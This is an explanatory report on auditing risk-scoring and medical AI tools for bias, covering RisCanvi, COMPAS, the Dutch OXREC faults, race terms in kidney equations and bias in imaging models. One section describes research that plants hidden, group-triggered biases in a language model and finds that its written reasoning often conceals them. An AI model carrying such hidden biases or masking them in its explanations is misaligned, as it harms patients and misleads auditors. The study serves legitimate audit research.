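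### RisCanvi: an audit from outside and one from inside

Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009. Staff assess prisoners every six months, on 43 factors in the full version or 10 in the screening version, and the tool rates their risk as low, medium or high. A judge deciding on parole sees the result in a report on the prisoner. According to El Periódico's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir* (2021), the factors include a lack of money, work or family support, so the score may penalise people for being poor.

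For years, outsiders had little information about RisCanvi. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* identifies a 2014 official report as the only source of figures on the tool's performance. In 2023, someone filed a formal claim against the Justice Department for the documents that set out the basis of the system. *Resolució 1136/2023, de 30 de novembre* (2023) records that the two sides settled the claim by mediation.

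Eticas therefore audited the tool from outside. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum describe how Irídia, a Catalan group that defends prisoners' rights, helped the auditors find interviewees and win their trust. The auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers, prison psychologists, social educators and one of the staff who validate the scores. They also compared the tool's risk factors with public data on reoffending. Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*, reports that this dataset covered 3,600 people released in 2015 and was the only public one the auditors could find.

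The interview results were more convincing. The prisoners whose lives the score affected knew the least about it. Prison workers said they didn't know how the tool reached its ratings and didn't feel able to contradict them. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff changed the result in fewer than 5% of cases. The low rate could mean that they defer to the tool or that they mostly agree with it.

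Eticas also concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable and unfair, and found "arbitrary correlations" between risk factors. This part of the case is weaker because Eticas had only one old dataset and could not test the current version. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led the tool's design, replied that it had changed substantially since 2015 and that from 2016 it distinguished between kinds of reoffending.

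Dribia Data Research, a Barcelona-based data firm hired by the Catalan government, audited RisCanvi using the government's internal records and the code. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) is dated six months before Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024), which states that nobody had scrutinised RisCanvi before Eticas. Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. It found that the shorter version made more errors for foreigners when predicting reoffending. The shorter version also underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30, which matters because a missed warning can lead to a death.

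Dribia's reassurance about the full version deserves some caution. Dribia accepted differences between groups as long as the ratio of their error rates stayed below 1.2, but a tool that misses nearly all reoffenders can hardly fail that test on missed cases. The full version missed 81% of the people who reoffended, counting only a "high" rating as a flag. If it missed 81% in one group, it could miss 97% in another and still pass, although it would then catch 19% of reoffenders in the first group and 3% in the second. Dribia didn't report a gap anything like that. It also had much less data on reoffending than on incidents inside prison.

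Access to the software revealed that the code had no documentation and that any change to it depended on one particular consultant at an outside supplier. Comparing scores would not have revealed these problems. Dribia recommended publishing the code, opening anonymised data to researchers, and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

The Justice Department did not answer Euronews's questions about the Eticas audit. When the newspaper Ara asked about RisCanvi in early 2025, the department cited the audit it had commissioned and said the tool's predictive capacity was "robust" and comparable to that of foreign instruments. It planned to recalibrate the tool that year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). By then, Andrés Pueyo and David Férez-Mangas had studied 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017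 and 2022. They found that 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, and so no current score to audit. Many of those rated low risk had also been violent.

None of this shows that judges would do better without RisCanvi. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who researches such tools in Catalonia, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If it overestimates some group's risk, the officials it replaced might have overestimated that risk more.

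### What each kind of access allowed

| Audit | Records | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica on COMPAS | Individual scores and arrests, from public records | Secret | The reporters had to match the data themselves |
| National Institute of Justice on PATTERN | Federal prison files and later arrests | Published | Results arrive years late, and the department commissions the review of its own tool |
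| Eticas on RisCanvi | Interviews and one public dataset | Not fully disclosed | No way to test the current version |
| Dribia on RisCanvi | Internal records | Full code | Little data on reoffending after release |

The official reviewers had the best data. PATTERN shows that a government will sometimes publish an unflattering result about its own tool several times, but publication has not removed PATTERN's overprediction. Interviews can reveal that nobody understands a score, but an outside auditor needs individual records to measure how its errors differ between groups.

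ProPublica put its audit's data and calculations online, which allowed Barenstein to find the follow-up mistake and others to try different definitions of fairness. The drawback is that researchers have relied on those records ever since. Of the studies that Atkinson and Casagrande reviewed, 79% concluded that AI can or does contribute to bias in risk assessment. But most of the studies used the Broward records, and further studies of the same people add little evidence about a different tool in a different state.

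### What a defendant can contest

Eric Loomis tried to challenge COMPAS as a single defendant, after a Wisconsin judge saw his score at sentencing. The state's Supreme Court ruled on his case in 2016. According to Brookings, he made three arguments. He said the sentence was not individual to him, because the score drew on how groups of people had behaved in the past. The court answered that the judge had not relied on the score alone. He said he couldn't check the score's accuracy, because the company kept the calculation secret. The court thought it was enough that he could see COMPAS's inputs and output. He also said that using his sex was discrimination, and the court replied that it made the predictions more accurate.

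The Broward figures give the court some support on that last point, since a high rating there overstated women's risk relative to men's. The ruling looks weaker on secrecy. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and Northpointe told ProPublica that education and employment were among the factors but would not reveal the specific calculations. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports evidence that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. A defendant who sees only the answers and the final score can correct a wrong answer, but can't check the calculation. A federal prisoner can check it, because the Justice Department publishes the points for each PATTERN item. Many of the Catalan prisoners whom Eticas met did not know they had a score.

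A published formula would have let Loomis check his score for arithmetic errors, but he could not have shown from that score alone that COMPAS was wrong more often about people like him.

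## The inspection of the Dutch probation algorithm

Dutch probation officers began using a recidivism score called OXREC in 2018. Unlike COMPAS, OXREC had a published formula, but the probation service's software calculated the score wrongly for about seven years. Nobody noticed until the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the program code in its first investigation of algorithms. The inspectorate published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") on 12 February 2026, and the probation service stopped using OXREC the same day.

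### How the score worked

Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands. They advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service on suspects, convicted people and prisoners. An internal government note, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that this advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

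A probation officer looked into nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, money and addiction. The officer then had to enter 13 facts into OXREC, including age, sex, time in detention, past violence, income and neighbourhood. The software returned the person's chance of reoffending within one and two years, for any offence and for violent offences. It also rated the risk of any offence as "low" below 30%, "medium" from 30% to 50%, and "high" above 50%. For violent offences, the cutoffs were 10% and 30%. Officers could depart from the result if they gave reasons. They used OXREC about 44,000 times a year.

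Researchers at the University of Oxford developed the model in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a weight. In the formula for violent offences, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from a person's total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. The formula then converts the total into a percentage.

### What the inspectors did

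From January to October 2025, the inspectors studied the service's policies, training material and research papers. They interviewed managers, privacy and software staff, and five probation officers. They also spoke to the Dutch data protection authority, the national human rights institute and Gijs van Dijck, a professor who had criticised OXREC in 2020. They read the program code and its design documents, and used the log of changes to the code to establish when each fault began.

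To measure the effect of the faults, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the published formulas and weights and once the way the probation service's software did. This required no records of real people and no data on who reoffended, so missing outcomes and biased arrest figures could not distort the result. The comparison can show how far the software departed from the published model, but not whether that model was accurate for Dutch offenders.

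The inspectors also examined three scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. They found no errors in that software, though the service had no evidence that two of the three scores worked on Dutch men.

### The faults

OXREC has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The service's software used each formula for the wrong group, so prisoners' risks came out too low and other people's too high. The swap was therefore a latent bias against people who had not been in detention. Suppose a prisoner's answers give him a 52% risk under the prisoner formula and 46% under the other. He belongs in the high category, but the software would have put him in the medium one.

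The software also classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The swap cancelled out this mistake by giving these people the prisoner formula, which was the right one for them. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The response mentions "some" other adjustments but doesn't specify whether they covered the six-month rule.

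The third software fault was in the formula for general reoffending, which gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a Cox model, the correct weight multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.77, and the wrong one by 1.67. A drug user whose risk score should have been 40% would have received about 38%.

Other problems came from how the service and the developers adapted the model to the Netherlands. The weights came from data on people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the service applied them to Dutch suspects and to convicted people who had never been in prison. A Dutch trial before the launch found that OXREC greatly overestimated reoffending and ranked people less accurately than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75. In response, the developers lowered everyone's score by the same factor, which corrected the average but left the relative weights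 unchanged.

The service also defined 11 of the 13 facts differently from the Swedish data. In the Swedish data, people counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. A weight calculated using the Swedish definition may be wrong for the Dutch one.

The original model used two more inputs, severe mental illness and migration background. The Dutch trial had no data on severe mental illness, so the software scored everyone as if they did not have it. Officers could not enter a psychosis even when they knew of one, and people with severe mental illness got scores that were too low.

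The service left out migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids direct distinctions by ethnicity. The software gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Such an average can work for predicting the total number of reoffenders in a population, but it is wrong for each individual, who should get either the full weight or none under the model. The Inspectorate explains that dropping a variable properly requires recalculating the other weights without it. The service could have done this with data from the trial or data it had collected since 2018.

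### How large the errors were

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage risk too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average understatement | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overstatement | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The software put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending, and most of these wrong categories were too low. The percentage it calculated was never exactly right, although rounding sometimes hid the error. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less there, which suggests that the swap caused much of the error.

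The press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) states that the probation service assessed the risk incorrectly in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The full report gives 21%, which is closer to a fifth and is a share of possible combinations of answers rather than of recommendations. The simulation included each combination once, so a 60-year-old woman with a high income and a drug problem counted as much as a 22-year-old man with no job. The share of real people placed in the wrong category could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

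It is unclear even whether the software more often overstated or understated the risk in real cases. The swap lowered prisoners' scores and raised other people's, so the answer depends on how many of the people assessed had been in detention. If most had not, the software may have overstated the risk more often.

The 21% also depends on what counts as correct. The inspectors compared the software with the full published model, which includes migration background. The service could not lawfully have used that variable, so part of the difference comes from leaving it out. A model retrained without it would be a better benchmark, but nobody has made one.

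The service could get a more realistic figure by running the right formula on the answers that officers have entered since 2018. This figure would still miss the effect of severe mental illness, which officers had no way to enter.

### The 2020 warning about neighbourhood and income

In 2020 Van Dijck warned in a Dutch law journal that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. Officers entered a postcode, and the software converted it into a neighbourhood score using official socio-economic statistics. Some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so the score can be a proxy for ethnicity.

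The probation service and Seena Fazel, one of OXREC's developers, replied in the same journal. They argued that the Dutch version contained no ethnic variables and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted probabilities by only 0 to 2% on average. An opposition member of parliament then asked the government whether it had tested for indirect profiling, and if not, whether it would. The minister offered no test and answered in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020) that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity, and made the predictions more reliable.

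Neither reply included a comparison of the scores of people with and without a migration background. The two replies are also hard to reconcile, because a variable that barely changes the predictions can't make those predictions much more reliable.

The Netherlands' human rights institute published rules for risk profiling in 2021 and updated them in 2025. The institute treats neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, so an organisation may use them only under strict conditions. For example, it must show that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The inspectors found that the probation service had not met these conditions and concluded that its use of the two variables was prohibited.

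That is a legal finding about what the service failed to demonstrate. It doesn't establish that OXREC treated people with a migration background worse than others who were equally likely to reoffend, because neither the service nor the inspectors measured this. Measuring it would require an outcome audit like ProPublica's that includes records of migration background.

In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the responsible state secretary told parliament that distinctions by neighbourhood and income can be justified under strict conditions. The service is investigating these variables and will remove one only if it leads to an unjustified distinction. The state secretary also agreed with the questioner that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic.

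The service could settle part of this dispute by retraining the model without the two variables and measuring how much accuracy it loses. By the service's own account, dropping the neighbourhood score would change little. The effect of dropping income is unknown. But greater accuracy alone would not justify keeping either variable, because a neighbourhood score may improve the predictions partly by predicting police activity.

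### Whether the wrong scores changed advice or sentences

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgments matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases. As with RisCanvi, they may have deferred to the score or reached the same conclusion themselves. The five officers the inspectors interviewed gave mixed accounts. Some said that OXREC counted as much as their own assessment and could settle a doubtful case, while others said that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. The Inspectorate also cites a study by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, which found that the OXREC score and a person's criminal history influenced the final judgment most, but that OXREC was not decisive.

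The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OXREC result. All of them cited the prediction of general reoffending, which had larger errors. The inspectors did not examine whether any score had changed a sentence.

The ministry argues that the advice always rested on human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. The state secretary said there were no known cases of people wrongly receiving heavier punishments because of such scores. This is weak reassurance if, as the government maintains, such cases are impossible to identify. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, conceded that OXREC might have led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

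The ministry is probably right about individual cases, but the average effect is easier to study. A person who scores 49% and a person who scores 51% have almost the same risk, yet the software labels one medium and the other high. If officers rate people just above the cutoff as high risk much more often than people just below it, the label is influencing their judgment. The service records both the scores and the final judgments, so it could make this comparison.

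### The pause

The Inspectorate told the service and the ministry about its provisional findings in mid-2025, about seven months before the pause. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the government explains that the service could not stop sooner because it first had to prepare new working arrangements for its many officers. Officers now assess the risk without OXREC, and a colleague may check their work. The service intends to bring OXREC back after checking all of the software and making the other improvements.

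The inspectors also classed OXREC as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, although most of the resulting duties would not apply to it for several years. The service disagreed because OXREC does not keep learning while in use. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act does not require an AI system to do so, but they consider it an open question whether a traditional statistical model counts as AI. A broad definition could cover much of the everyday statistics used in medicine, education and finance, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect people's liberty.

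### Why the faults lasted

Publishing the formula did not reveal the errors, because nobody compared it with the software. In 2020 the government was asked how much access the probation service had to OXREC's source code. The minister replied that the service understood the algorithm, because the developers had described their methods in open, peer-reviewed articles. But those articles described the Oxford model, and the service's own software had by then been using the wrong formulas for two years.

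The pre-launch trial could not have revealed the swap either. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested the model on 9,072 released Dutch prisoners and 6,329 people on probation. They took each person's data from existing records, so the trial tested the model and not the program that officers would use.

The swap was easier to find than most latent biases. Probation reports included the OXREC percentage, so a defence lawyer who knew the client's answers could in principle have recalculated it and found the error. The service could also have entered data for one invented prisoner and checked the result by hand. But it had too few software tests to catch the error, and no single person or body was responsible for its algorithms.

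An outcome audit would probably have caught it too. If prisoners' scores were about five points too low, close to the average understatement in the simulation, the gap would have been noticeable among 1,000 prisoners with a risk of around 40%, because chance would rarely move their reoffending rate by more than three points. The service could have run this check by about 2021, when the first people it scored had been followed for two years, but it never checked the predictions again after the launch.

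Individual officers had little chance of noticing problems with the scores, because they often didn't learn whether someone had reoffended and the software didn't show them how much each fact had contributed to the score. The software displayed the OXREC result just before asking for their final judgment. The inspectors saw a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking.

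The training added to that risk. A podcast from the service's academy told officers to take OXREC seriously and compared the reliability of their own judgment to a coin toss. It also suggested they could adjust their judgment if it differed from OXREC's category and the score was within a point or two of the boundary. An officer who thought 34% looked too low for a prisoner therefore had little reason to suspect the software.

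## Reading formulas, training data and models for hidden bias

The Dutch inspectors found OXREC's faults by comparing its code with a published formula. People who examine a tool directly don't have to wait years for outcomes, and they may learn why a bias arises. But OXREC's formula has only about a dozen terms. An image or language model has millions or billions of fitted numbers that nobody can read one by one, so researchers examine its training data or test what information its internal calculations contain instead.

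### The race term in the kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. An equation published in 2009 combined creatinine with age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The final figure, called the eGFR, is roughly how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter each minute.

In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black and a White patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 before the race term. The White patient qualifies, but the race term raises the Black patient's estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high. Black patients qualified only when their unadjusted estimate fell to 20 ÷ 1.159 = 17.3. If both patients' unadjusted estimates fall by two points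 a year, the Black patient qualifies about 16 months after the White patient.

Anyone could read the multiplier in the published equation, and specialists had a reason for it. In the studies behind the equation, Black participants' kidneys filtered more, on average, than those of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. The multiplier applied this average difference to every Black patient, however muscular or frail.

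According to Interwell Health's *Changes Underway May Shorten Black Americans Wait Time for a Kidney Transplant*, at least one university health system was challenging the use of a race multiplier in kidney function estimates by 2017. Kidney specialists in Boston recalculated the estimates for 2,225 Black patients without the multiplier, and about 3.1% would have moved up the transplant queue. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race from the equation.

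The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. In 2023 it told transplant programmes to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom those estimates had delayed (Durham, 2025). Durham quotes Jazmin Evans, who thinks some of those affected "will probably never know this happened to them".

By June 2025, 21,119 Black patients had moved up the waiting lists, according to Nancy Lapid of Reuters. The American Kidney Fund says they were credited with just over a year and a half of waiting time on average. Researchers associated the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, and found no significant change in the rate for other candidates. But the policy can't help people who never got onto a waiting list, and the old equation had also delayed referrals to kidney specialists, as Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, points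 out.

### Keeping or removing race terms

The main argument for keeping race terms is accuracy. Removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation lowers Black patients' estimates by 14%. If their kidneys filter more than other patients' kidneys at the same creatinine level, those estimates will be too low on average, and a doctor might prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. The Digital Medicine Society answers that developers should replace race with more relevant clinical and social variables instead of just deleting it.

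There is a replacement for kidney function formulas that use race. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that the 2024 international guidelines reject race as an input because it is a social category. The article also describes growing support for equations that add cystatin C, a second blood marker, for decisions that need more precision, such as drug doses.

A formula can stay accurate after race is removed. One calculator estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Its old version predicted lower chances for Black and Hispanic women, which may have discouraged some from trying. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* reports that a version without race has excellent calibration and a similar AUC.

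Race terms can also increase the care that Black patients receive. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists a heart-risk calculator that gave Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients whose risk factors were otherwise the same, which may have led doctors to prescribe them more statins. A doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) welcomes the race-free PREVENT equations, which became the standard in March 2026. Whether Black patients benefit from the change depends on how much any extra statins were helping them, and the formula doesn't contain that information.

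KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, reports that more specialties and institutions have turned away from race-based tools in recent years. An earlier count in the trade magazine For The Record found that developers had changed seven of 48 clinical calculators that used race. Revising a calculator doesn't guarantee that practice will change. Lung function was among the seven, but in October 2025 Durham still listed a common lung test that uses a different expected lung capacity for Black patients, which makes it harder for them to join a transplant waiting list.

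Measuring the effect of removing race from a formula requires keeping race in the records. According to Lapid, the researchers who studied the kidney policy warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the national kidney database could undo decades of progress in monitoring inequities. Without those data, they could not have compared transplant rates before and after the change.

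### Searching training data for shortcuts

A model that learns from images or notes may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Unlike a multiplier of 1.159 in a formula, a shortcut isn't written out where a reviewer can read it. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic treated mainly high-risk patients, used a different camera, and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer, and then do worse on a smartphone photo without one.

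*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. The team comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026. G-AUDIT measures two things for every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the clinic.

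**Utility** measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose two clinics each supply 500 photographs, and 40% of one clinic's and 10% of the other's show cancer. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, with 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even chance. Overall, 25% of the photographs show cancer, so the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces the average uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.09 bits, is the attribute's mutual information with the label. G-AUDIT adjusts this figure for chance and rescales it so that an attribute identical to the label would score 1.

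**Detectability** is how well a computer can infer the attribute from the input alone. The researchers train a separate model to guess the clinic from the photograph, then measure how much its guesses reveal about the true clinic on photographs it was not trained on. A single model might recognise cancer and guess the clinic with more cancer patients, so G-AUDIT trains one model on the cancer photographs and another on the rest.

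An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both utility and detectability. A model gains nothing in training by using an attribute that has no utility, and it can't use one that isn't detectable in the input.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign, leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
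|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The image's original size was among the most likely shortcuts, even though the researchers had first resized every image to the same dimensions. Original size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. An auditor who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed it.

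To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and linked it to cancer about as strongly as image size was. They trained a model on these images and tested it on others where the link was reversed. Its AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the link held. This is a worst case, because few real hospitals would have images in which such a link was completely reversed.

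The second test used 5,201 passages from medical notes, which experts had labelled for stigmatising language, such as writing that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth. On two of the three tasks, the medical specialty that produced the note had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. All the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still harm particular groups by making different errors for them, even without using race or sex directly.

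The third test used 34,386 intensive-care records, labeled by whether the patient died. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it may be a legitimate sign of severe illness. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a useful medical sign from a shortcut, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the attributes.

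G-AUDIT also can't show whether a particular model uses a shortcut, because it examines only the data. Its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), provides some evidence that the approach works. In experiments with hundreds of trained models, the screening reliably picked out nearly invisible marks that biased the models.

The method cannot detect some kinds of bias. It considers only recorded attributes and assumes the labels are correct, so it would not have detected the problem with using cost as the label in the health-cost algorithm. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not predict the cancer label in this collection. A model trained on too few images of dark skin could still miss more cancers in patients with dark skin.

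A language model's associations can also differ from those in its training text. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested a model trained on hospital notes by hiding a word in 98 real sentences and changing the patient's stated race and gender. Of 32 significant differences in the model's predictions, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word counts in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients', but the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

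Soetan's conclusion that the model itself generates most of this bias seems too strong, because the counts use each patient's race from the hospital database, whereas the model could learn only from mentions of race in the notes. The paper also reports 32 significant findings in one place and 17 in another. Still, the results suggest that counting words in the training text is a poor substitute for testing the model.

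### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believed that they could not identify a patient's race from a scan, and that race therefore played no part in most image analysis. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The models achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

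Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what information the models were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Predictions stayed accurate when all the training images came from one hospital or one machine. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance. They could not identify the signal, which makes it hard to remove.

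Not every kind of scan gives this result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well, even at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the models were detecting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

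Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether models trained to find disease also use demographic information such as race. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. To test whether a model's internal features contained this information, they kept those features fixed and retrained only the last step to predict age, sex or race. The retrained step predicted these attributes well.

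Models whose features contained more information about a patient's demographic group also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age among models that classified X-rays as normal or abnormal, and 0.71 for race among models used to detect fluid around the lungs. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

A correlation doesn't prove that a model uses race or age as a shortcut, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may contain such information without using it. Older patients also have more heart disease, and even the best possible model usually has different error rates for groups with different base rates. The researchers got better evidence by changing the training. Methods that removed group information, or gave more weight to the group with the worst results, closed a 20-point age gap in detecting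 enlarged hearts and kept a similar AUC. In recognising normal X-rays, though, models with fairer error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, a conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved in theory.

A model could also make more errors for some groups because their images are harder to read. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested this by comparing a large chest X-ray model with radiologists. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists'. If difficult images were the whole explanation, the radiologists should have had similar gaps.

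### Corrections at a new hospital

Hospitals often use models trained elsewhere, so Yang and colleagues tested their corrected models on X-rays from other places. They examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. In three more, fairness on the original data had only a weak positive correlation with fairness on the new data. Evidence of fairness at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to fairness at another. The models that revealed the least about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new sites.

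Only two of the study's six X-ray collections, from Boston and Stanford, recorded race, so the evidence on whether racial fairness transfers between hospitals comes from one pair.

Altering the training images may also help. *Drop the shortcuts* found that image augmentation, which trains a model on modified copies of its images, made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, describes pathology models that infer a patient's race or sex from tissue slides and use that information in their diagnoses. The review links this to lower accuracy for under-represented groups, including African American patients in lung cancer classification. A training method called FAIR-Path cut the disparities by up to 88.5%. Because that is the best result, a hospital should expect a smaller reduction and would still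 need to check the model on its own patients.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (March 2026) reported a more reassuring result for a model that reads pathology reports, the text that describes a slide, to determine where a cancer started. Few of the features the model relied on also helped to predict race. Removing these shared features changed accuracy for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. Results varied more in smaller groups, which had too few patients to measure the effect precisely.

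### Planting a bias and looking for it

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's biases, so an auditor can't know how many an audit missed. Researchers can instead plant a known bias and check whether the auditor finds it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. They trained versions of it to favour one of three answers to medical exam questions: rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training also included cases without the relevant characteristic, so that the bias would appear only for the target group. 163 models learned their bias well enough.

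The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It received ten of the biased model's answers, three of them from cases that could trigger the bias. It could then question the model for up to 15 turns and present medical cases of its own. It was told that the model might or might not be biased. A third language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the planted bias.

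Wang and colleagues report these scores instead of the percentage of biases found. On average, the auditor scored highest on the race bias and lowest on the age bias. The difference closely followed how often the biased models' written reasoning revealed the bias. When the models gave the biased answer, their reasoning openly used race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age only 9%. Checking for bias by reading a model's explanations would therefore usually miss the age bias.

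Tools for examining a model's internal activity gave mixed results. In one case, a model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor correctly identified underdosing. The auditor's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In an age-bias case, a tool that pushes the model towards honesty made it invent a lithium prescription. The auditor followed this false lead, never tested age, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

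Without the internal tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so its results may partly reflect low effort. However, it used the most turns on the age bias and still did worst there, so extra questions alone may not be enough.

Planted biases differ from those a model picks up from real records, and the way researchers plant a bias can affect how easy it is to find. For example, models with the race bias were easier to audit if they had kept more of their medical accuracy. The scores also come only from biased models, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag an unbiased one.

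The planted biases were large, too. The race bias counted as successfully planted only if the model chose the low dose in at least 60% of the relevant questions, compared with about 26% for the original model. A bias that changed one answer in twenty would be much harder to find from ten examples and a few follow-up questions.

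## Paired-case tests of language models

Auditors can run a paired-case test on a language model without reading its internal numbers. They give the model two cases that differ only in a group marker, such as the word "Black" or "White", and compare its answers, as in the experiment with fictitious résumés described earlier. Because the test doesn't use later outcomes, biased arrest records and missing outcomes can't distort the result.

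### How the test works

1. Write a case in which group membership should make no difference. Sickle cell disease is a poor choice for a test of race, because it is much more common in Black patients.
2. Make copies that differ only in the marker.
3. Give each copy to the model many times, in separate conversations and in random order.
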